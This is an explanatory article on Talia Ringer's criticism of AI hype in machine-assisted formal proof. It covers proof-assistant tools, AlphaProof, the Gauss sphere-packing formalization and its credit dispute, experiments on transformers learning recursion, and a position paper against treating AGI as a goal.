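# Talia Ringer's criticism of AI hype and claims about language model reasoning

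## Talia Ringer's work and how computers check proofs

Talia Ringer is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who builds software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some of that software runs on large language models, which are neural networks that are trained to predict text and can also write code and proofs. Ringer publicly criticizes how companies announce AI results in mathematics and divide the credit for them. Ringer also disputes what others infer from those results about reasoning and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

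Ringer's criticism comes from inside the field. According to the biography attached to their talk abstract, *Language Models For Formal Proof*, they worked as a software engineer at Amazon for three years, finished a PhD at the University of Washington in 2021 and spent part of 2022 at Google, working on language models for formal proof. Their doctoral work introduced proof repair. A proof about a program tends to break when someone changes the program, and repair tools fix the proof automatically. Proof repair is part of proof engineering, the study of how people build and maintain large bodies of computer-checked proofs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave Ringer a Young Faculty Award for machine learning tools that use relations between kinds of data to automate proofs (Adams, 2024, *Talia Ringer receives DARPA Young Faculty Award*). For 2026–27, Capital One is funding their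 project on matching the code a model writes with what that code does when it runs. Ringer therefore has a professional stake in these tools working, and their complaints about hype (public claims that go beyond what a result shows) are unlikely to come from a belief that language models are useless for proofs.

Ringer publishes on X, Mastodon, Bluesky and a personal website, and in journals, where their work includes a commentary in *Nature* on Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and experiments on whether language models learn recursion. The papers are easy to find and date, but the record of the posts is patchier. One surviving copy of the Mastodon account, where Ringer wrote about the meeting of mathematics and AI in March 2026, covers about a week. A copy of the Bluesky account (Ringer, 2025) runs from April to July of that year and consists largely of reposts and lab news, and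 a co-author wrote the thread there about AGI. Reposts are weak evidence of what Ringer thinks, so the most reliable sources are their signed papers and the dated sentences they wrote themselves.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle, Agda or Coq (now Rocq), is software in which a person or a program writes a proof and the computer checks each step. In *Proofs and Conversations*, a colloquium abstract for mathematicians, Ringer (2024) wrote that these tools were once on the fringes of mathematics and that their use is growing. Lean now dominates. Ringer finds this understandable, because a community needs a critical mass, but also worrying, because the choice of tool affects which kinds of mathematics people represent in it.

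Work in a proof assistant starts with a specification, the formal statement to be proved. Translating ordinary mathematics into the assistant's language is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it.

A small lemma from a graph-colouring project in Coq shows what happens next. The program stores a graph as a table that lists each node's neighbours. A function, *adj*, returns a node's set of neighbours, or the empty set if the table has no entry for that node. The lemma states that if *i* belongs to *adj(j)*, then the table has an entry for *j* and that entry contains *i*. At first Coq displays a single goal, the lemma itself. The user types commands called tactics, which transform the goal. One tactic splits it into two goals, one for each possible result of looking up *j*. If the lookup found a set, then *adj(j)* is that set and the claim follows at once. If it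 found nothing, then *adj(j)* is empty, which contradicts the assumption that it contains *i*, so this case cannot arise. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Tactics are ordinary programs and can have bugs, so a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proofs they produce against the rules of the logic. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any incorrect proof the tactic produces. In some systems, such as Lean, anyone who distrusts a particular kernel can export the proof and check it with one written by someone else.

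### Attaching a language model

Proving software correct takes a lot of labour. A large study of compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM, found bugs in all of them except CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, but CompCert's proof is more than three times as long as its code. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023), written with Markus Rabe of Google and Yuriy Brun of the University of Massachusetts, starts from this problem.

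A language model can do some of the writing. It receives the specification, perhaps with the text that precedes it in the file, and produces a candidate proof, which the proof assistant runs. If every step passes, the theorem is proved, even though the model is often wrong. If a step fails, the proof assistant prints an error message, which can be given to the model with the failed attempt so that it can try again. Ringer describes language models as "unreliable but flexible and natural", and the older symbolic methods as having the opposite strengths. This process combines the two by using a symbolic method to check the model's guesses. Because bad guesses are rejected, a system may produce 64 candidates and need only one to pass. The success rates that researchers report for such systems usually count a theorem as proved if any attempt passed.

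Baldur was an early version of this design. It used a language model to generate a whole proof at once, whereas earlier tools generated one step at a time and searched through the possibilities, consulting the proof assistant at each step. The team started with 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Minerva, a Google language model for mathematical text, and trained them further on Isabelle proofs. They tested Baldur on 6,336 theorems held back from a collection of about 183,000. With 64 attempts per theorem and the preceding text of the file as context, the larger model proved 47.9%. A search-based language model had proved 39.0%, and Sledgehammer, a symbolic tool that calls automated solvers, 25.6%. Thor, which combined a language model with Sledgehammer, proved 57.0%. Thor and Baldur together proved 65.7%, because each proved some theorems the other didn't.

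The repair step gave a small gain. A second model received the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote a new attempt. After a single first guess, one repair attempt per theorem proved 266 more theorems, or 4.2% of the test set. But each repair requires another run of the model. Compared with using the same computation for a fresh guess, repair gained only 1.5 percentage points, from 34.8% to 36.3% with the smaller model. When the team withheld the checker's error message and supplied only the theorem and the failed proof, repair did no better than guessing again.

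Context helped more, raising the smaller model's rate from 40.7% to 47.5%. First and Ringer examined five theorems that the model proved only with context, and in three of them it had copied and adapted a nearby proof. Such copying is useful to an engineer in the middle of a project, but it also makes the headline rate a poor guide to how the tool would do on a new project, because the test theorems were picked at random from files whose other theorems could be in the training data. The paper acknowledges this, and also that some test proofs may have been in Minerva's original training text.

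A later tool, *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), makes more use of failed proofs, since a wrong proof often contains correct pieces. Ringer is a co-author of the paper, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. Cobblestone first tries CoqHammer, Coq's counterpart to Sledgehammer. If that fails, it has a language model generate four whole proofs and runs each in a "fail-safe mode", which puts a temporary placeholder where a step breaks and carries on, so the tool can still find correct steps after an early error. It keeps the parts that pass and starts again on the remaining goals, up to a limit of 20 samples from the model.

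The graph lemma is an example from the paper. CoqHammer could not prove the whole statement. The model's proof had errors, but it split the claim into two sensible parts. CoqHammer then proved one part on its own and the other after the model supplied the first steps.

The team drew 100 theorems at random from each of four collections of Coq proofs and used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 for the main runs. PALM, the strongest competing system on most of the collections, also uses a language model, and the team allowed it about the same amount of text.

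| Test set | CoqHammer alone | PALM | Cobblestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqGym | 30% | 52% | 48% |
| coq-wigderson | 27% | 30% | 38% |
| PnVRocqLib | 23% | 35% | 44% |
| coq-bb5 | 27% | 41% | 43% |

CoqGym is the only set that was public before GPT-4's training data ended, and the only one where PALM outperforms Cobblestone. An average Cobblestone run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes. Cobblestone relied on CoqHammer as well as the language model. With CoqHammer switched off, it proved only 25% of the CoqGym theorems and 16% of those from coq-wigderson, fewer than CoqHammer proves alone. Hints taken from the human proofs (which earlier lemmas to use, how to break up the goal) raised the totals to 58% and 55%, counting every theorem that at least one version of the tool proved. The failures tended to be long proofs, or proofs that never split into separate goals and so gave the tool no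 partial success to keep.

These percentages describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and don't show what AI can prove now. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was produced with the company's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The meaning of a checker's acceptance of a proof has changed much less.

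### What a checked proof leaves open

A kernel compares a proof with a statement. Whether the statement is the one its author had in mind is a separate matter, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a verified sorting function and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". Here is a function that meets it, with a proof that Lean accepts:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

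theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (mySort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the theorem is true and the proof is sound. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. If the theorem included that requirement, it would have no proof, because the function turns the list [3] into the empty list. A system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may well find such a gap before a person does.

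Specialists also leave gaps in formal statements. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, contains formal statements of the prize problems and marks two of them, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete and "not a valid target". A proof of either statement as written would not settle the real problem. In March 2026 Ringer reported a bug in their own project's axioms, the statements that a proof may use without proving them. An error in an axiom is worse than a weak specification because the checker will accept whatever follows from it. Ringer then asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the list of about 40 axioms with the source document, without identifying the faulty one, and it found the bug. Ringer called that "promising" but did not yet know whether the rest of its output meant anything.

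Lean's official manual makes the same reservation, saying that a check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement matches the intended one and that nobody has tampered with how Lean interprets it. For high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", the manual also recommends writing the statement in a separate trusted file, with the proof left blank, and using a tool called comparator to test whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

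The Riemann proof went through all of these checks, which no human reader could have done by hand. The statement was the easiest part to check. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already held a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the exported proof. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had produced the proof, but the result does not depend on Sutherland's checks alone. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean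 and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export file, and that two separate tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. The communities certified the proof as correct one day after its release.

That settles whether the theorem is true, but not who had the ideas or whether anyone understands the argument. A proof can pass the kernel without any record of which steps came from a person, a model or earlier literature. Cornelißen wrote two days after the release that nobody yet understood the argument, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, a report for NPR, asked whether anyone ever would. In March, Ringer reported wide agreement at a meeting of mathematicians and AI researchers that the field needs more data on the thought processes and mistakes that lead up to a proof. A finished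 Lean file preserves very little of this. Ringer dates their own interest in such data to a paper they wrote in 2019.

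## Ringer on announcements of AI results in mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its theorem prover AlphaProof had helped achieve a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. The company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025, almost sixteen months later, and the journal ran a commentary by Ringer alongside it.

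### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean and is modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The position is the list of goals still to be proved, and a move is a tactic. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. AlphaProof tries the promising tactics in Lean and continues from the resulting goals. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other seven, the position is worth −7 rather than −10. This rewards splits into parts of similar difficulty.

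The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples of a tactic applied to a position in Mathlib. Most of its skill came from later practice, but few practice problems existed in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations can miss the original meaning, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, which AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove and learn from the result.

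A mistranslation would have mattered at the Olympiad, because a proof of the wrong statement earns no points. Experts therefore translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand after the organizers released them, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Four of the five non-geometry problems asked for an answer, such as all functions with some property, which had to be found before it could be proved correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. To find the proofs, AlphaProof then trained on simpler and more general variants of each problem for two to three days per problem.

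AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. With the geometry problem, the total came to 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The score stands because the proofs were complete and Lean had checked them. The comparison with a silver medallist is weaker because it leaves out the experts' translation and the days of computing, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems and read them in their own language. Computing time also made a large difference on past Olympiad problems, of which AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days.

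Google DeepMind (2024) opened its announcement by saying that AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning "has the potential to unlock new frontiers" in science, but conceded in the next paragraph that current systems still struggled with general mathematics problems. In the journal, Hubert and colleagues wrote that AlphaProof's successes lay mainly in competition problems, which draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, and that research mathematics also requires building new theory. They added that training on this scale was probably out of reach for most academic groups. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), was less precise than either and exaggerated the result by saying that the system "can prove complex mathematical theories". AlphaProof proves individual theorems, and its makers had listed theory building among the things still to be done.

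The paper also treated Ringer's research fairly. Although AlphaProof builds its proofs step by step, Hubert and colleagues wrote that Baldur, the tool Ringer developed with First and others, had "pioneered whole-proof generation". Credit was a much more difficult issue in the next episode, which began with a group of mathematicians who had no product to announce.

### Sphere packing and Gauss

In 2016 the mathematician Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the one centred on the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric grid of points. The balls in that arrangement fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. The proof uses a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found in 2003. If a smooth, rapidly decaying function *f*, not zero everywhere, is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform *f̂* is never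 negative, then no packing can be denser than *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this bound equals the density of the E8 packing.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, launched a project in March 2024 to formalize the proof in Lean. Nobody doubted the theorem. Avigad (2026) explains in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the participants wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries that later work could use. Jeremy Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and directs a US institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, so he is a sympathetic source and hardly an opponent of the technology.

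By early 2026 the team had written about 20,000 lines of Lean. They had defined packings and density, stated the main theorem, constructed the magic function and developed much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions of a complex variable used to build it. They had also written a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides the proof into small tasks. One of the larger gaps was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one piece of the magic function, *a*, unchanged and reverses the sign of the other, *b*. This required deforming a path of integration that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined, and Mathlib had no theorem that covered such paths.

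The Sphere Packing Project has published its own account of what happened next. The team opened its code to the public in June 2025 and welcomed help from AI companies. That autumn the start-up Math, Inc. reported that its system Gauss had filled 30 of the gaps, including a version of an integral the team had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of this work and then stopped writing, so the team assumed it had lost interest. On 30 January 2026 the company's chief executive, Jesse Han, asked Hariharan for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested doing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had finished it.

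The maintainers write that calling them shocked would be an understatement. They reviewed the code to make sure that Gauss had not changed their definitions, added axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, or tampered with the proof checking. During the review, Gauss produced a complete proof for dimension 24. The two sides announced the results jointly on 23 February.

Hariharan was blunter in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, calling it "our project" and saying that the team had worked hard on it for two years before Math, Inc. solved it. The team had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. explained the company's silence by saying that it was too small to improve its system and work on the project at once. Poiroux said the company had used the eight-dimensional proof to test the new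 version, and the complete result "totally surprised us". Poiroux also conceded that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences". The company's own announcement describes finishing the project as a goal it had set itself. It could have had that goal and still been surprised to achieve it, but it could also have told the team about the goal.

In Math, Inc.'s defense, the code was public, and Hariharan and Viazovska had openly invited AI companies to take part in a talk that December, so nobody needed permission to finish the proof. Avigad objected to how the company went about it, for which the mathematician Matt Ballard had coined the phrase "drive-by proving". Avigad reports two fears in particular. Most of the team were early in their careers, and a press release could have presented two years of their planning as a success for AI alone. The company might also have declared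 the project "done", leaving little reason for anyone to turn the code into something usable.

Neither fear quite came true. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says that the company "helped" verify the results, names the human team, describes their blueprint and definitions, and acknowledges that a proof that compiles is "not the end of the story". Avigad credits the company with cooperating on the wording, which suggests that the complaints had some effect before anything became public.

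### How much Gauss did

On the day of the joint announcement, Hariharan (2026) opened a thread for questions, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, on the Lean community's chat server, and other users asked how much people had helped Gauss. Poiroux replied that Gauss had reached a complete proof in five days with no mathematical hints. People had requested some technical changes, such as an upgrade to a newer version of Lean, and Poiroux had merged the code with the team's latest version by hand. Poiroux named the version of the project Gauss had started from but would not share the history of its later work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked who had made the key definitions. Chris Birkbeck, one of the maintainers, thought people had made all of them. An AI tool counted 161 new definitions in Gauss's code, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly basic.

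Gauss worked largely alone for five days, starting from a plan and definitions that had taken people almost two years. Those five days should be compared with the time the remaining work would have taken, not with the two years already spent. According to Math, Inc., the team had estimated another six months with existing tools, so the saving is still remarkable. The 24-dimensional proof is better evidence of independence, because Gauss completed it in two weeks with only the original paper as its guide, though the argument builds on the eight-dimensional one.

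The company also measured its achievement in lines of code, about 200,000 for both dimensions, and compared this with human projects that had taken years. Line count is a poor measure because removing repetition shortens a proof without making it less of an achievement. Gauss's output had peaked at 500,000 lines before the company used Gauss to shorten it.

Two months later, Poiroux and six members of the human side published a joint account of the eight-dimensional case. The news aggregator PulseAugur recorded the first version under the title *A Milestone in Formalization*. The later, more modest version, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), gives Gauss full credit for the missing proofs, including the awkward path of integration, and then describes the state of the code. The code had grown from 20,000 to 80,000 lines before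 a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Gauss had also proved that 4 = 2 + 2 and re-proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Generating the proof had been easier than cleaning it up, and the team was still working out how closely Gauss's argument followed the one in the blueprint.

The paper attributes the scepticism to an "initial misalignment" of objectives. The team wanted readable, reusable mathematics, while Gauss had worked directly towards a theorem that compiled. The difference was visible in the code three days after the announcement, when a visitor to the chat thread noticed that the main version still had a placeholder for the proof of the main theorem. Gauss's proof was in a separate submission, waiting for people to edit it.

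Outside accounts of the event vary. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* credits Gauss with a "decisive role" but describes it as helping with "certain intermediate steps", which understates Gauss's contribution. The text of Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* describes a collaboration between people and AI, but its headline credits AI with the verification and adds that mathematics "will never be the same". Strictly, Lean's kernel did the verifying, and Gauss wrote much of what it verified. On Hacker News, under salkahfi's post of the company's announcement (2026), one reader concluded that the result had been "formalized entirely autonomously", despite the company's careful wording about its human partners, and another replied with Avigad's correction.

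A headline on the aggregator Digg also misreported Ringer's post, crediting them with a warning about "deep reasoning" that the post does not contain.

### "The work I was doing"

On 8 June 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Ringer as saying that companies were "going to claim to subsume the work I was doing". The remark concerns Ringer's own research and what they expected companies to claim about it. Hariharan has said that it was not about claims made in the sphere-packing incident, although beside that story it looks like a charge against Math, Inc. The joint paper does not list Ringer among its authors or the contributors it thanks.

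Ringer had written about credit for that research before, asking on Mastodon in March 2026 whether to feel "complimented or annoyed" that proof repair had become so common that people no longer cited the thesis work that introduced it. That complaint is aimed at anyone who works on proof repair, including academics, who also forget to cite each other. A company's claim to have subsumed a field is harder to answer because most academic groups cannot afford to train a rival system. They also cannot examine the claim closely when the company withholds the record of how its system worked, as Math, Inc. did with Gauss.

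By then other mathematicians were making the broader accusation openly. In late May, *AI and formalization* (Baez, 2026) pointed colleagues to a discussion of the danger that AI companies would formalize famous results in a form people can't easily understand or use, and so deny mathematicians the credit for formalizing them first. That credit matters more to a doctoral student than to a company. A second formalization of the same theorem is hard to publish, even if it is the one everybody ends up using.

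### Notes from the expMath meeting

Ringer's most direct comments on relations between the two fields date from March 2026, a few weeks after the sphere-packing announcement. Ringer had just attended the opening meeting of expMath, a DARPA programme that also helped fund Gauss, and posted seven short notes based on their conversations with mathematicians there. One reads in full "What a time to be alive!" None mentions Math, Inc. or sphere packing.

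In the first note, the critical one, Ringer saw "a big culture clash between math and AI" and said AI researchers urgently need to respect mathematical culture if they want fruitful collaborations. Ringer remembered the same clash in their own field, programming languages, in 2021 and 2022. The note is advice to people Ringer wants to work with, and it fits the sphere-packing case well. Gauss produced a proof with no gaps, which is the standard AI developers tend to use, but the mathematicians had been working to a different standard.

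In another note, Ringer suggests a technical remedy for part of the problem. Mathematicians often prefer one definition of an object while autoformalization works better with another, typically the one in Mathlib. Proof repair could carry theorems and proofs from one to the other, a use Ringer had not previously thought of. Gauss's code contains a similar mismatch, except that the Mathlib definition was the better one. Birkbeck found that Gauss had written its own definition of the width of a cusp, a quantity attached to certain groups of matrices. That definition covered only groups of 2 × 2 matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1, whereas Mathlib's allows real entries. Keeping Gauss's theorems but discarding its definition would require repair.

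Discussing Lean's dominance, Ringer concluded that other proof assistants need more work. AlphaProof and Gauss show how Lean's lead can grow without anyone intending it. AlphaProof learned its tactics from Mathlib, and Gauss completed a project that people had already set out in Lean. Each success adds more Lean proofs and gives the next company another reason to choose Lean. A mathematician who prefers Agda gets none of those proofs in a form Agda can check.

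Ringer also noted that mathematicians want benchmarks "by and for mathematicians" and are learning that making them is a difficult skill. The sphere-packing team had run into this difficulty in November 2025. The team and the organizers of a Lean event in Bologna planned a challenge in which AI systems would attempt three tasks from the project, each with an informal statement and proof. To keep the test fair, the team would run the systems itself, with the same materials and a fixed time limit. According to the Sphere Packing Project, only one company was interested and able to take part, and the others they approached said they could not give the team access. The organizers postponed the challenge.

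A looser test attracted more entrants. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, withholding their solutions, which were each about five pages long. They tried two commercial systems, with unimpressive results, and invited developers to submit answers by 13 February. Avigad reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten, and that experts called an OpenAI solution to one problem "completely correct and also quite beautiful". The problems were new and the judges were mathematicians, so this was good evidence that AI could do research-level work. But the developers ran their own systems, so the organizers lacked the control over computing time and human help that the Bologna team had asked for.

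## Ringer on claims that language models reason or approach general intelligence

A correct answer to a hard problem does not show how a system found it. In 2023 and 2024, Ringer and five co-authors studied how models reach their answers, using much easier problems that were small enough for the team to work out which rule a model had learned and whether it was correct.

### Adding one

*Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of transformer models on structural recursion, which defines a function on an object by applying the function to the object's smaller parts. The first author, Dylan Zhang, was a doctoral student whom Ringer co-advised. The findings are the joint work of six authors, with Ringer listed last.

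The simpler of their two tasks was to add one to a binary number. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1 and the process stops. If it is 1, it becomes 0 and the same rule applies to the digits on its left. If only the leading 1 remains, it becomes 10. So 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). The task comes from Ringer's work on proof repair, where a tool that moves proofs between tally-style and binary numbers has to discover something that behaves like this function. According to the paper, a person can work out the rule from a handful of examples.

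The team trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on pairs of consecutive numbers. The largest training set went up to 131,072. Each model had two layers for reading the input and two for writing the output. The models were almost always right, and to find out how they worked, the team changed either the digits already written or the signal that marks each digit's position while a model was still answering. When numbers were written in the usual order, a model could recover from changed digits, but a changed position signal could make it start the final run of zeros too early or stop writing.

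The team reconstructed the rule from this. The model copies everything before the last 0 in the input, writes a 1, and fills the remaining places with 0s. For 1011 (eleven), it copies 1, writes 1 and adds 00, which correctly gives 1100 (twelve). But 111 (seven) contains no 0, so there is no place to write the 1. The model failed on every unseen number made up entirely of 1s. In 91% of these failures, the output was one zero short, like answering 100 (four) instead of 1000 (eight) for the number after seven. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023), the reconstructed rule correctly predicted these failures.

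Such numbers are rare, with only 17 up to 131,072. Duplicating the rare cases in the training data helped considerably and did little harm elsewhere. But a developer would need to know the model's shortcut to know which cases to duplicate.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can be highly accurate while following a wrong rule, but weaker evidence that it needs recursion to learn the right one. When the team reversed the digits, the model learned to write 0s until it had written its first 1, and then to copy the rest. That rule isn't recursive either, but it resembles the way people carry a one on paper. A loop can compute this function as well as recursion can, provided it covers every case.

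### Trees

The harder task was listing the values in a branching tree. For example, a tree with *a* at the top, *c* on its left and *t* on its right is written as *a (c) (t)*. A preorder traversal lists the top value first, then the left part, then the right, giving *a, c, t*. An inorder traversal puts the top value between the two parts, giving *c, a, t*. Although the two definitions are almost identical, after training on 20,000 random trees the small models could do preorder traversals of unseen trees but failed completely at inorder ones. The written form of the tree already has its values in preorder, so a model can do a preorder traversal by copying the letters and ignoring the brackets, but it has to use the brackets for an inorder traversal.

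GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a similar weakness. On trees five levels deep, its first answer was right 100% of the time for preorder and 50% for inorder. Writing out every intermediate step reduced the inorder score to 10%, often because GPT-4 put the top value first, as in preorder. On the adding task, writing out the steps raised its score from 20% to 30% in the usual digit order and from 20% to 45% in reverse.

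All these scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test items per setting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the GPT models "lack the intrinsic ability" to understand and carry out structural recursion from examples alone. Testing two models on so few items cannot support that conclusion.

Ringer used a more everyday example in a 2024 talk at the TYPES conference, *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Proof Automation*. A request to ChatGPT for a function over the left leaves of a tree produced one that missed the left leaves on right branches. The mistake is easy to make, as a version of the task in Lean shows. Here the numbers are stored in the leaves:

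```lean
inductive Tree where
  | leaf (n : Nat)
  | node (l r : Tree)

def leftLeaves : Tree → List Nat
  | .leaf _           => []
  | .node (.leaf n) r => n :: leftLeaves r
  | .node l r         => leftLeaves l ++ leftLeaves r
```

Whether a leaf counts depends on which side of its parent it is on, and the leaf doesn't record that, so the middle case has to check one level down. After finding a left leaf, it also has to search the right subtree. If it returned only `[n]`, it would miss any left leaves there. For a tree with 1 on the left and a node holding 2 and 3 on the right, it would return only 1 instead of 1 and 2. Lean would still accept this version because it terminates and returns a list of numbers, and a test on a tree that branches only to the left would not catch the error.

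### What later work found

The experiments with small models have held up better than the conclusion about large ones. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a transformer with two layers and two attention heads can walk through any tree branch by branch if it writes down each move. This takes 2(*n* − 1) steps for a tree with *n* nodes. The models that failed at inorder traversal also had two layers and two heads, but they had to produce the answer directly. The theorem shows that suitable settings for such a network exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Zhang and colleagues had made the same distinction when they pointed out that one could build a transformer by hand to add one to numbers of limited length.

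Trained networks still tend to rely on shortcuts. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a four-layer network trained on tree-shaped problems scored just as well after the researchers shuffled the values among the leaves, so it was ignoring the tree's structure. Marking the end of each subtree did not help on its own. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) finds that networks reliably learn to visit a tree level by level, because the next node follows from the latest entry in a written queue. Networks have more difficulty going branch by branch because the information they need is scattered through the earlier steps.

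With large models, developers now often supply the recursion from outside. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 did worse as its input grew from about 8,000 tokens to a million, but it still did well when it could write code to split the text and call a language model on the pieces. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Each call starts a fresh context and returns only its answer to the caller, so the model can work through a very long computation with little text in its context at any moment.

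The method is fragile in practice. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that one level of calls raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% on a long-text benchmark, but that a second level led to endless further calls. Each condition had one run of 20 samples, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Handing the work to an ordinary program is often simpler. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026), the coding model grok-code-fast-1 solved 47.7% of problems whether it reasoned in prose or traced through code without running it, and 56.0% when a computer ran the code.

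That supports splitting the work between a model and a symbolic program, as Ringer's own tools do. It doesn't support the claim that language models cannot handle recursion. Lean defines even the whole numbers recursively, and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026.

### AGI as a research goal

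Ringer is also one of sixteen co-authors on *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), which argues much more broadly that AGI is a poor goal for the field to organize itself around. The paper does not argue that AGI is impossible or far off, and it deliberately avoids defining the term. Ringer's website lists them as one of three joint last authors, but the paper does not identify who wrote which part. On Bluesky, Ringer (2025) added only a light remark unrelated to the argument. The paper is therefore evidence of a position Ringer was willing to sign, in wording chosen by the group.

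It describes six "traps" that, in the group's view, talk of AGI makes worse.

**Illusion of Consensus.** People use the term "AGI" as if they agreed on its meaning. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 suggested that its agreement with Microsoft required systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The best reply is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which separates disputes about goals, predictions and risks, and grades AI systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this approach avoids the trap. They also say that people can usefully disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, so disagreement alone is no reason to abandon a goal.

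**Supercharging Bad Science** is the trap closest to Ringer's complaints about hype. If nobody has said exactly what a system is supposed to achieve, almost any result can count as progress. The group describes three ways this happens.

One problem is that a test may not measure the ability it is named for. Researchers had described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that implies a human faculty the experiment had not tested. Another is confusing engineering with science. A high benchmark score shows that a tool works on that benchmark, but it tests a theory only if the researchers have said what result would count against the theory. The last is presenting exploration as confirmation, when researchers happen to notice a pattern and then write it up as the hypothesis they set out to test.

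The recursion experiments meet this standard fairly well. Zhang and colleagues name a function, give its correct output and explain the failures with a rule specific enough to be proved wrong. But they report both noticing the failures and predicting them, without making clear which came first. If they noticed the failures first, the rule did not predict them.

Morris and colleagues answer the measurement problem by proposing tests built from real tasks that people value. The position paper cites examples of bad science but offers no evidence that research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. A company can also pursue AGI and still produce a result that doesn't depend on the term, such as a checked proof of a named theorem.

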